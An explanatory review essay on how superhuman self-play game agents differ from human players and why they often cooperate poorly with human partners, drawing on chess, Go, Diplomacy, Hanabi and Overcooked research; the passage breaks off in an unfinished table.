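# Inferring Intentions in Games: How Human Play Differs from Superhuman AI Play, and What That Means for Cooperation

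## Games, self-play and what it means to infer an intention

Computer programs now beat the strongest human players at most famous competitive games, including chess, Go, poker and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Most of these programs do not seem to play the way people do. Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, attribute the difference to how people infer other players' intentions from their behaviour and plan around them. A program can beat a champion without inferring intentions, but it is less clear that it can work well with a human teammate without doing so.

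In their example, several cooks in a kitchen have to make a meal without talking, with no head chef and no history of working together. Someone must fetch the vegetables, and everyone can reason that Bob is the obvious choice because he is closest. When Bob starts walking towards the vegetables, the others take this as confirmation and turn to other tasks, and Bob knows that they have understood.

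"Intention" here means the goal or subtask a player is currently pursuing (getting the vegetables), as distinct from the player's beliefs about the situation (that there are vegetables left to get). Inferring intentions is part of theory of mind, the wider ability to attribute goals, beliefs and knowledge to others and use them to predict what they do. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives an everyday example. A driver who comes up to a group of stopped cars and cannot see past them infers from the other drivers' stopping that a pedestrian is crossing.

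Lim and colleagues offer the contrast between programs and people as an impression and did not measure it. They did test an artificial cook, which helped its team more when it had a model of its partners' intentions.

### How a program learns to win

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training a game-playing agent mostly means adjusting its policy. In self-play, the agent practices by playing against, or with, copies of itself. It receives a reward, often just the win or loss at the end, and training makes the actions that led to reward more probable, without anyone labeling its moves as good or bad.

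Many agents also use search. Before moving, they try out possible continuations from the current position, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and pick the move with the best prospects. Search and self-play combine in a cycle, which *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes roughly as follows. The agent has a policy and a value function, which estimates the final result from any position. An improvement step, such as search, uses both to find better actions than the policy alone would choose. The agent plays a batch of games with those actions. Training then fits the policy to the actions and the value function to the results, and the cycle starts again with a stronger player.

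AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, with no human games to copy, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), self-play is faster than starting from the games of human grandmasters. By contrast, AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent, was trained with a term that kept it close to a policy learned from human play, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The term was meant to speed up learning and help the agent explore, not to help it fit in with people.

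Self-play has also become cheap. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with plain self-play on wins and losses, using four graphics processors for seven days. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reached a far superhuman level for a few thousand dollars in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces where much more expensive efforts had failed. In Go, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, won a match against the program KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start in the deciding game (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

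### Best responses, equilibria and three kinds of game

The outcome of self-play depends on how the players' scores relate to each other. In an invented example, two cooks must each decide at the same moment whether to fetch an onion or a plate, and a soup needs one of each. The table lists cook A's points, then cook B's, under three scoring rules.

| A fetches | B fetches | Common-payoff | Zero-sum | Mixed-motive |
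|---|---|---|---|---|
| onion | plate | 20, 20 | 20, −20 | 5, 15 |
| plate | onion | 20, 20 | 20, −20 | 15, 5 |
| onion | onion | 0, 0 | −20, 20 | 0, 0 |
| plate | plate | 0, 0 | −20, 20 | 0, 0 |

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same score. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other side's loss, as it would be if cook B gained points whenever the soup failed. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, both cooks want a soup, but whoever carries the plate keeps most of the points, so each would like the other to fetch the onion.

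A best response is the policy that scores highest against, or with, a given set of other players. If A always fetches onions, B's best response under the common-payoff rule is to fetch plates. Anthony and colleagues warn that a best response can be arbitrarily poor against policies other than the ones it responds to. In this example, if A switches to plates, B's policy of fetching plates scores nothing.

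An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. The common-payoff column has two obvious equilibria, A on onions with B on plates and the reverse. It has a third in which both cooks choose by tossing a coin. Against a coin-tosser either choice earns 10 points on average, so neither cook gains by changing alone, although they earn only half of what they could by coordinating. Bard and colleagues describe a similar trap in games of communication, where players have no reason to listen if nobody sends useful signals and no reason to send them if nobody listens.

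When two copies of a learning agent practise under the common-payoff rule, A may happen to fetch onions slightly more often at first. B then scores slightly better by fetching plates, which makes onions a better choice for A, and the two soon settle into a fixed division of labour. A second training run may settle on the opposite one. Each pair scores 20 every time, but if cook A from the first run is paired with cook B from the second, both fetch onions. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, because the players can take their strategies from different equilibria without either doing worse. This is much of the reason self-play works so well in those games. Under the saboteur's rule, the only equilibrium is for both cooks to choose by tossing a coin.

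Zero-sum games are unusual but have taken up a large share of the research. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) finds some common interest in the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct ways two players with two options each can rank the outcomes. Adding a third player usually removes pure conflict, since two of the three can then gain by joining against the other. A rough keyword count in the same work found that about 10–15% of citations on multi-agent topics in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers.

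### Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy

Most of the evidence on cooperation between people and game-playing agents comes from three games that are not two-player contests.

Overcooked is a 2016 video game about running a shared kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version that later studies used. Two cooks share a small grid. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, leave them for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both players 20 points. They repeat this until time runs out. Both players can see the whole kitchen, but not what the other is about to do. The floor plans create different problems. In one, the cooks keep colliding; in another,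 neither can serve a soup alone; and in a third, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them round. Lim and colleagues used their own version, which adds chopping and deducts a point from each order for every time step it waits.

In Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The 50 cards come in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour from 1 up to 5. On a turn a player does one of three things:

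- give a hint, which names one colour or one rank and points out every matching card in a teammate's hand, and which uses up one of eight information tokens;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which costs the team one of three lives if the card does not fit.

Completing a stack also recovers a token. The team scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, though many studies count its cards anyway. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to specify both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards it needs, so players have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Even beginners in their first game will confidently play a card when a hint has given only its colour or its rank, because they reason that their teammate must have had a purpose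 in pointing to it.

Diplomacy puts seven players on a map of Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of them supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, captures centres by occupying them, and wins by holding 18. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit, or, if it is a fleet, carry an army over water. All units are equally strong, so support decides most fights. In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France orders its unit in Paris to Burgundy while Germany orders one there from Munich, and neither gets in. If France's unit in Marseille supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. If Italy attacks Marseille in the same turn, the support fails and neither unit gets in, so Germany needs Italy's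 attack to keep France out.

In the original game of Diplomacy, players negotiate before each turn. The no-press variant forbids messages, so players can signal only through their orders. According to *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), a player can propose an alliance by supporting someone else's unit, declare war by placing units in a threatening way, or suggest a draw by convoying units to Switzerland. When a game ends in a draw, a common scoring rule divides one point among the surviving players in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get about 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11.

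*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) classes Diplomacy as a seven-player zero-sum game because the scores add up to a fixed total. But unlike in chess, some players can gain jointly at the expense of the rest, as *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains. Any two players in Diplomacy therefore have reason both to cooperate and to fear each other, which makes the game mixed-motive in practice.

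### Four abilities that need not go together

Playing strongly, playing as people do, modelling other players and being a good partner to someone new are four different things. Modelling other players means representing their goals, beliefs or likely actions and using this to choose one's own actions. A player that wins does not necessarily understand its opponents, and one that does understand them would not necessarily make a good teammate.

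Strong play need not look human, because training on reward favours whatever wins, whether or not people have played that way before. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Libratus, which outplayed poker champions in 2017, used aggressive "overbets" that were not part of top-level play at the time.

Strong play also does not require a model of the particular opponent, since a good enough fixed policy is hard for anyone to exploit. Ataraxos, the Stratego program of Sokota and colleagues, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. It played a fixed strategy throughout, and Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses across the series. The program does infer something from its opponent's behaviour. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) describes a second network that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces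 are from how they have moved, but these estimates did not develop into a model of Niemeijer as a player.

An imitation model is a policy trained to predict recorded human actions. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in chess, Go and Diplomacy, such models have played worse than the people they imitate. An imitation model can also predict actions without representing anyone's goals or beliefs, because it can learn directly which action usually follows which situation.

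A player who models others can still be a bad partner if the model is wrong. In one of Carroll and colleagues' cooking simulations, a planning agent with an inaccurate model of its partner did far worse than one with the correct model, because the two cooks got stuck. But a team that has drilled a routine can work well with little modelling; Lim and colleagues mention the military, fire crews and high-end restaurant kitchens.

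A strong agent isn't necessarily a good partner either, because a policy that plays well with copies of itself may rely on habits that nobody else shares. DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version, but Bakhtin and colleagues report that it played poorly with agents other than itself in the full game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a milder failure in a version of Overcooked that has both onions and tomatoes. Onion soup takes fewer moves, and an agent that has practiced only with partners who make it disrupts the plan of a person who would rather cook tomatoes.

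A perfectly human-like agent would not necessarily be the best partner for a person, because the best response to someone is often to do something different from what they do. Carroll and colleagues found that an imitation model cooperated with a simulated person better than self-play agents did, but less well than an agent trained to respond to a model of human play. A good joint score also does not guarantee that people will want to play with an agent. In a 2021 Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, cited in *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), people preferred rule-based partners to ones trained by reinforcement learning, although the scores were similar.

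## How the moves of chess engines differ from those of people

In chess, researchers can measure in unusual detail how machine play differs from human play, because people play millions of games online each day and chess sites record every move, along with the players' ratings and clock times. A player's rating rises when they win and falls when they lose. On Lichess, the free site that supplies most of the data, the average rating was 1525 in 2020, and one player in ten had a rating above 2000.

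### Counting matched moves

The usual measure of how closely a model plays like people is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the person played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, computed it on nine test sets of 10,000 games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They left out the fastest games. They also dropped the first five moves by each player, which people mostly play from memory, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. About 500,000 positions remained in each set.

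The measure doesn't reflect a model's confidence or how bad its wrong guesses were. For example, if 40% of players in a position move a knight, 35% move a bishop and the rest do something else, a model that gives exactly these probabilities scores 40%, the same as a model that gives the knight move 100%. Even a perfect model of a population therefore scores well below 100%. Some studies add a likelihood measure, which depends on the probability the model gave to the move played and so favours the first model. Neither measure covers how long the person thought.

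### Maia and its successors

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg first tested two engines. Stockfish searched a large tree of continuations and scored the resulting positions with expert-written rules. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learned by self-play. At their best, Stockfish matched 41% of human moves and Leela 46%.

Chess sites often weaken an engine for ordinary players by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. Limiting Stockfish's search did not make it play more like a person. Every depth-limited version matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones, and the strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including much weaker players. One mid-strength version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

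Maia is a set of nine models that imitate human play using AlphaZero's type of neural network. Each was trained on 12 million human games from one rating band. At their best, the models predicted about 51% to 53% of players' moves. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 model predicted the moves of players rated 1100. Each model was most accurate near its own band, usually one band above it, and less accurate further away in either direction. Players at a given level thus have a recognisable way of playing, but the levels overlap a great deal. Any two Maia models chose the same move in 65–79% of positions.

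Maia-2 replaced the nine models with one. As *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes it, the model sorts ratings into 11 categories and learns a list of numbers for each. It combines the lists for the player and the opponent with its encoding of the position, so its predictions for the same position can differ depending on the players' ratings.

Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), represents the board differently from earlier Maia models. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns which squares affect each other in a given position. For a square with a rook on it, these are the squares a rook's move away. Maia-3 also uses the seven previous positions, which Maia-2 does not. In a small version of the model, this history raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly at low ratings, presumably because a player's recent moves reveal something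 about their plans and weaknesses.

On the same 884,049 positions from 2022, Maia scores 51.6%, Maia-2 52.0% and Maia-3 57.1%. The previous best was 55.9%, by Allie, which processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, reached 53.7%.

These figures slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because the test set leaves out openings and time trouble. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) tested Maia-3 on games from May 2026 and measured 57.5% with similar exclusions and 55.5% on all play, including very fast games that Maia-3 was not trained on. The paper's own model, which uses the players' clocks, reached 57.9% with the exclusions and 56.8% on all play.

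Accuracy also depends on the player's rating. Monroe and colleagues report that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and middling players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found that a smaller version of Maia-3 reached 62–63% for players rated 2500–2800 and 60–61% for those rated above 2800. So the best models still fail to predict about half the moves of ordinary players and more than a third of those of experts.

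Monroe and colleagues think weak and strong players' moves are hard to predict for different reasons. Weak players are inconsistent and might choose another move if they met the same position again, which limits how accurate any model can be. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to model, so better models should still improve predictions of their moves. Consistent with this, larger models improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. But Monroe and colleagues inferred the limit for weak players from accuracy levelling off, and did not measure how often the same person repeats a choice.

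### Individual players and the clock

Some of what a skill-level model misses is specific to the individual player. According to the Maia Chess project's site, a model can recognise a player from their moves alone. Carlson notes that training Maia further on one person's games raised accuracy by 4–5 percentage points but took at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the original model was often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) needs only about 20 games because its method first matches the newcomer to similar players from a well-documented set. Carlson found that, among players rated above 2500, a compact description of each player's style improved the likelihood measure by only about 0.3–1.5%.

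Accuracy in predicting moves may be the wrong measure of a player's style. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 great players of the twentieth century, including Fischer and Kasparov. Adding a search lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%, but brought the overall distribution of moves closer to the player's own. The distance between the two distributions fell from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means identical. Two samples of the same player's games were 0.046 apart. The researchers caution that the search may simply have smoothed the distribution, so a low distance does not prove that the model plays like the person.

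Most of these models give too little weight to the clock. Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical models, only one with access to the clock. That access improved accuracy by only 0.7 points overall, but by 2.5 points when a player had less than 5% of their time left.

Including the clock had more effect on the kind of mistakes the model made. Engines measure a mistake by how much worse the move is than the best one available, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value). People lost 60 centipawns per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. Without the clock, the model played worse than people in comfortable positions and about 15 centipawns better than them in time trouble.

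These positions might have been harder, so Dziwniel and Lu also changed the clock while keeping the board fixed. People blundered on 11.6% of moves in severe time trouble. The model blundered on 11.4% with the true clock and on 9.0% when given a false one with plenty of time. It predicted an average thinking time of 1.3 seconds in these positions, close to the human average of 1.2 seconds. The version without a clock predicted 3.1 seconds. A program that paced itself that way would probably look odd to an opponent, though Dziwniel and Lu did not test this on people.

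### Search, mistakes and small differences in value

Engines examine far more continuations than people can. According to Carlson, the classic studies of expertise found that masters calculate little more than weaker players, and that their advantage comes mainly from recognising which moves to consider. Maia's results are consistent with this, because it predicts human moves best without looking ahead at all. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search, its accuracy dropped by 5–10 points, although later work found that search kept close to human play can improve both accuracy and playing strength.

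The moves of the very strongest players do show calculation. Carlson's system, Matilda, takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, has Stockfish score each one, and uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. This improved the likelihood measure by 4% for players rated 2800–2900, 12% for those rated 2900–3000 and 22% for those above 3000. The improvement was largest where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it.

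Carlson also reports gains below 1% for players at 2500–2800, but most of those positions had no engine scores, so the small gain is weak evidence of how much such players calculate. Cheating is another concern, since a player who secretly consults an engine would produce the same pattern. Carlson removed bot accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged. Predictions improved for 91% of the 105 remaining players above 3000, so a few undetected cheats are unlikely to explain the result.

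People's mistakes also follow patterns that models can learn. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Maia predicted even blunders better than Leela did. A separate network, trained on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, was better than simpler methods at predicting from the position whether a person was about to blunder.

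An engine's evaluation of a position is therefore a poor guide to how people will fare in it. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish scores as level and compared the results of human games with what the players' ratings predicted. White consistently did better than predicted in some positions and Black in others, typically by about two percentage points. The same positions favoured the same side in two groups with no accounts in common, and the other side spent longer thinking. The positions may not be the cause, because players who choose a particular line may know it better than their ratings suggest. Park's data cannot separate the two explanations.

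Engines also act on differences that people cannot detect. If one move is worth 30 centipawns and another 20, an engine plays the first every time. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) models a player's strength as a threshold, where the player can tell which of the two best moves is better only when the gap between them exceeds the threshold. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) makes this threshold depend on rating, since stronger players are better at telling close moves apart.

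The threshold is a simplification, but it fits one of McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's results. Both Maia and Leela predicted human moves better as the gap in value between the two best moves grew, often because the only good move was obvious, such as recapturing a piece. But Maia's lead over Leela stayed roughly constant, so choices between moves of similar value can't explain all of the difference between engines and people.

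### Sharing a side with a weaker partner

Players who copy an engine's recommended move often cannot follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem experimentally. Each chess game was played between two teams, each with a strong "senior" and a weak "junior". The juniors were copies of the Maia model for players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. The opposing senior was always a version of Leela whose rating the paper estimates at about 3050.

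They used two formats:

- In the tag team, a coin toss before each move decides whether the senior or the junior makes it, and the two may not consult.
- In hand and brain, a format that grandmasters also play for fun, the senior (the "brain") names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior (the "hand") picks the move.

Hamade and colleagues built three seniors to suit such a partner. The tree agent searches future positions using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. The expector simulates the other players directly. In the tag team, it considers the next two turns, averages its chance of winning over the four possible coin-toss results, and picks the move with the best average. As the brain, it names the piece type with the best average result over the moves Maia might make with it. The attuned agent is Leela with further training on games in these formats.

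The table gives each senior's share of the points against the Leela team, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column shows how the same agents did alone against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
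| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three beat Leela's team, although Leela easily beat them one-on-one. A second Maia in the senior role did very badly, so resembling the junior was not enough. The senior has to be strong and also account for how its partner plays.

Leela chooses moves as though a player of its own strength will also make the next one. Suppose one move gives a 90% chance of winning if Leela continues but only 60% if Maia does, because the right continuation is hard to find. A simpler move gives 85% with Leela and 80% with Maia. Leela would play the first move. But if a coin toss decides who continues, the simpler move is better, with an average winning chance of 82.5% rather than 75%.

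In the tag-team matches between the expector and Leela, the expector gave up 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But the expector's junior gave up 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior, which more than made up for the expector's weaker moves.

Part of that gap came from the expector choosing moves that led the opposing junior into errors. A version that only set such traps scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own partner scored 57.0%. In hand and brain, the tree agent had the best result even though its instructions made its own partner's moves slightly worse on average. A high score in these formats therefore doesn't measure only how good a teammate an agent is, though helping alone was enough to beat Leela.

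The seniors also depended on having an accurate model of their partner. The expector at first contained a copy of the model it was playing with. Hamade and colleagues then paired it with 23 models of individual Lichess players, but it still used the standard Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. It scored only 44% when the junior was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia 1100, so a partner's style mattered as well as its skill. None of the partners were people, and Maia predicts people's moves only about half the time.

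## Why self-play beats people but does not learn to cooperate with them

Self-play prepares an agent for players who choose as it does. Leela chose moves that suited a partner as strong as itself, and its team lost when the partner was far weaker. Self-play programs still beat human opponents who play nothing like them, because a mathematical guarantee protects a player in two-player zero-sum games but not in games with a partner.

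### What an equilibrium guarantees

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the matcher chooses a side by tossing the coin, and the opponent shows heads with probability q. The sides match with probability ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q), which is ½ for every q. The matcher therefore breaks even on average without knowing anything about the opponent, who could be a beginner, a champion or someone who knows the matcher's policy in advance.

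John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a policy of this kind. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average score when the first player uses policy x and the second uses policy y. Then

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v.

The left side is the highest score the first player can guarantee when the opponent knows x and picks the best reply. The middle is the lowest score the second player can hold the first player to. Both equal v, the value of the game, and an equilibrium policy guarantees at least v against any opponent. If the game favours neither side, or the players take turns playing each side, a player with an equilibrium policy will not lose on average.

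The stakes need not be even. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a standoff like those that often arise in Diplomacy. The table shows the first player's points, and the second player gets the negative of each number.

| | Second player chooses C | Second player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | −1 | 2 |
| First player chooses B | 1 | −3 |

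If the first player chooses A with probability p, the average score is 1 − 2p against C and 5p − 3 against D. Both equal −1/7 when p is 4/7. This is the best average the first player can guarantee, so the game slightly favours the second player. The calculation uses only the payoffs and no information about the opponent.

Self-play can find such probabilities through regret matching, which DORA and many poker programs use in some form. After each round, the program calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the policy it used. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. In matching pennies, if one copy shows heads too often, the other copy's regrets shift it towards the action that beats heads, and the first copy's regrets then shift it towards tails. Each copy's policy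 keeps changing in response to the other's, but its average over all rounds approaches a fair coin toss.

An agent trained in this way predicts its opponent's moves by using itself as the model. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a self-play program such as KataGo uses its own policy to predict the opponent's replies during its search. In a zero-sum game, the guarantee limits the harm a wrong prediction can do, at least for a program that has reached an equilibrium.

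### Weak opponents and trained exploiters

The guarantee sets a minimum, and a player who knew the opponent's strategy could often score more. In the uneven game above, a player who always chose A would win 2 points a round against an opponent who always chose D, while the equilibrium policy would lose 1/7 of a point a round to the same opponent.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, explain why equilibrium play still beats people in complicated games. If one player in matching pennies chooses by coin toss, the other player's choices are all equally good, so that player can't make a mistake. In larger games, people choose actions that lose value against an equilibrium policy, so the policy wins on average without any search for their weaknesses. Leaving the equilibrium to exploit an opponent's habit is risky because the opponent may drop the habit at any moment.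 Outside small games, the methods available in 2019 also needed far more hands than a person does to learn an opponent's habits.

The guarantee also assumes an exact equilibrium, which no program has in a game as large as Go, with about 10¹⁷² possible positions. The usual measure of how far a strategy falls short is exploitability, the amount by which an opponent's best response beats the value of the game. For example, a matcher who shows heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 0.2 points a round, because an opponent who always shows tails wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%. In large games, researchers can only estimate a lower bound on exploitability, by training an agent against a fixed copy of the program and measuring how much it wins.

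DORA shows how exploitable a superhuman agent can be. It learned France against Austria, a two-player version of Diplomacy, entirely by self-play. Five leading players, including the one ranked first, could practise against it as often as they liked before playing 26 games that counted. DORA averaged 78% after a correction for luck in its random choices, and none of the five had a winning record. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained an exploiter, starting from DORA's networks and training against a fixed copy of DORA, so that it learned a best response instead of an equilibrium. The exploiter won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA used extra computation during play to look for actions it had missed.

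The exploiter had an advantage over the human players because it could compute DORA's probabilities before each turn. It also had an easier task than DORA, since an agent that plays only against a fixed opponent doesn't have to keep its own choices unpredictable. The result shows that DORA was far from an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that a person could find the same weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary lures KataGo into surrounding territory with a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captures. Although the adversary loses to human amateurs, human experts learned its trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions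 per move.

KataGo's developer later added examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained adversary beat one updated version in 65% of games. Another new adversary won 56% of games against a version that had been trained further on the first adversary's games and searched 65,536 positions per move. Training against known attacks seems to have made new ones harder to find, but it did not remove the weakness.

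### Several conventions, each as good as the others

The example of the two cooks showed that a player can follow a perfect equilibrium in a common-payoff game and still do badly with a new partner. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) discusses a game in which two players each pull a lever without talking and score only if they pull the same one. Suppose there are ten levers, nine worth 1 point each and one worth 0.9.

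In each self-play run, the two agents settle on one of the nine better levers and earn the maximum score of 1. If each of the nine is equally likely to be chosen, agents from separate runs choose the same lever one time in nine and average about 0.11 points.

Two strangers who thought about the problem could do much better by both pulling the tenth lever. It is the only one that stands out, so each can expect the other to choose it, and they score 0.9. But self-play does not teach an agent to prefer that lever, because an agent paired with its own copy scores higher with any of the other nine. Longer training won't help, since the agent already has a perfect score in training.

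MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, measure this risk as vulnerability, which is an agent's training score minus its worst score when the other players change. A coin-tosser in matching pennies has a vulnerability of zero, because no opponent can push its average score below break-even. An agent that always pulls the third lever has a vulnerability of 1, its entire training score. Vulnerability depends on which new players you consider. If they all look for the lever that stands out, an agent that pulls the tenth lever has a vulnerability of zero.

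Larger games can have far more possible conventions, and people use only a few of them. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case. If agents could send each other free-form messages and learned only by self-play, they would almost certainly not learn English, however much computing power they had. They might understand each other perfectly but be unable to communicate with an English speaker.

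### When the other player makes a mistake

Carroll and colleagues also argue that when a program assumes a person will reply as well as possible, the person's mistakes can help the program in a zero-sum game but hurt both players in a common-payoff game. In their examples, the program goes left or right, and then the person makes a choice. In the zero-sum game, the program goes right because it expects 3 points there, but the person makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the program goes left because the best joint outcome, worth 8 points, is there, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

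In both examples the program assumes that the other player will play perfectly. In a zero-sum game, the score it predicts on this assumption is the lowest it should expect from its move, so a mistake by the opponent can only help. In a common-payoff game, the predicted score is the highest it can hope for, so a mistake by its partner can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. A program that expected the mistake might have chosen a safer move.

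Carroll and colleagues tested this in their version of Overcooked. They collected 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, divided each kitchen's games into two sets, and trained an imitation model on each set. One model served as a practice partner for an agent, and the other as a human proxy in the tests. They compared four kinds of agent:

- a self-play agent;
- agents from a population of three that trained with one another;
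- a human-aware agent, which in most kitchens began with self-play and then gradually switched to practising with the imitation model;
- the imitation model itself.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with themselves but much worse with the human proxy, where they struggled even to match the imitation model. The human-aware agent did considerably better. The proxy was slower and less skilled than a trained agent, which made some drop in score inevitable but doesn't explain all of it. An agent that had practised with the test proxy scored far higher with it than the self-play agent did.

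Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against the self-play agent and p < 0.01 against the population agents) but smaller than in simulation. In some kitchens, it scored higher with a person than two people did together.

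These results leave out 41 games. In many of them, participants mainly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would fail. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The evidence from real people therefore agrees with the simulations but is weaker.

The self-play agents' mistakes look like conventions that the human players didn't know. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and would wait for its partner to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play and population agents usually played as if everyone would go round in one direction for a given task, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and often adapted to the route its partner chose.

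People adapted too. In the smallest kitchen, some worked out the exact path the agent always took with a finished soup and kept out of its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that such adaptation is why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with the proxy, which could not learn. If they are right, part of the joint score came from people adjusting to the agent.

### Unfamiliar situations or different conventions?

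Another possible explanation for these failures is that a self-play agent sees only the situations that it and its copy create, so it may not know what to do when a partner leaves a plate somewhere unusual. Practising with a clumsy imitation model would help with that even if the model didn't resemble people. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the main cause, partly because the population agents should have met a wider range of situations and still did badly, but they did not rule it out.

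Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that it explains a good deal. They trained ten self-play agents separately in each of the five kitchens and paired them with one another, a test known as cross-play. They then trained another ten, pausing at intervals to let the agents play together and saving every tenth situation that came up. Each agent still practised only with itself, but started its games from these saved situations. The table gives average scores.

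| Kitchen | Standard, with itself | Standard, cross-play | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
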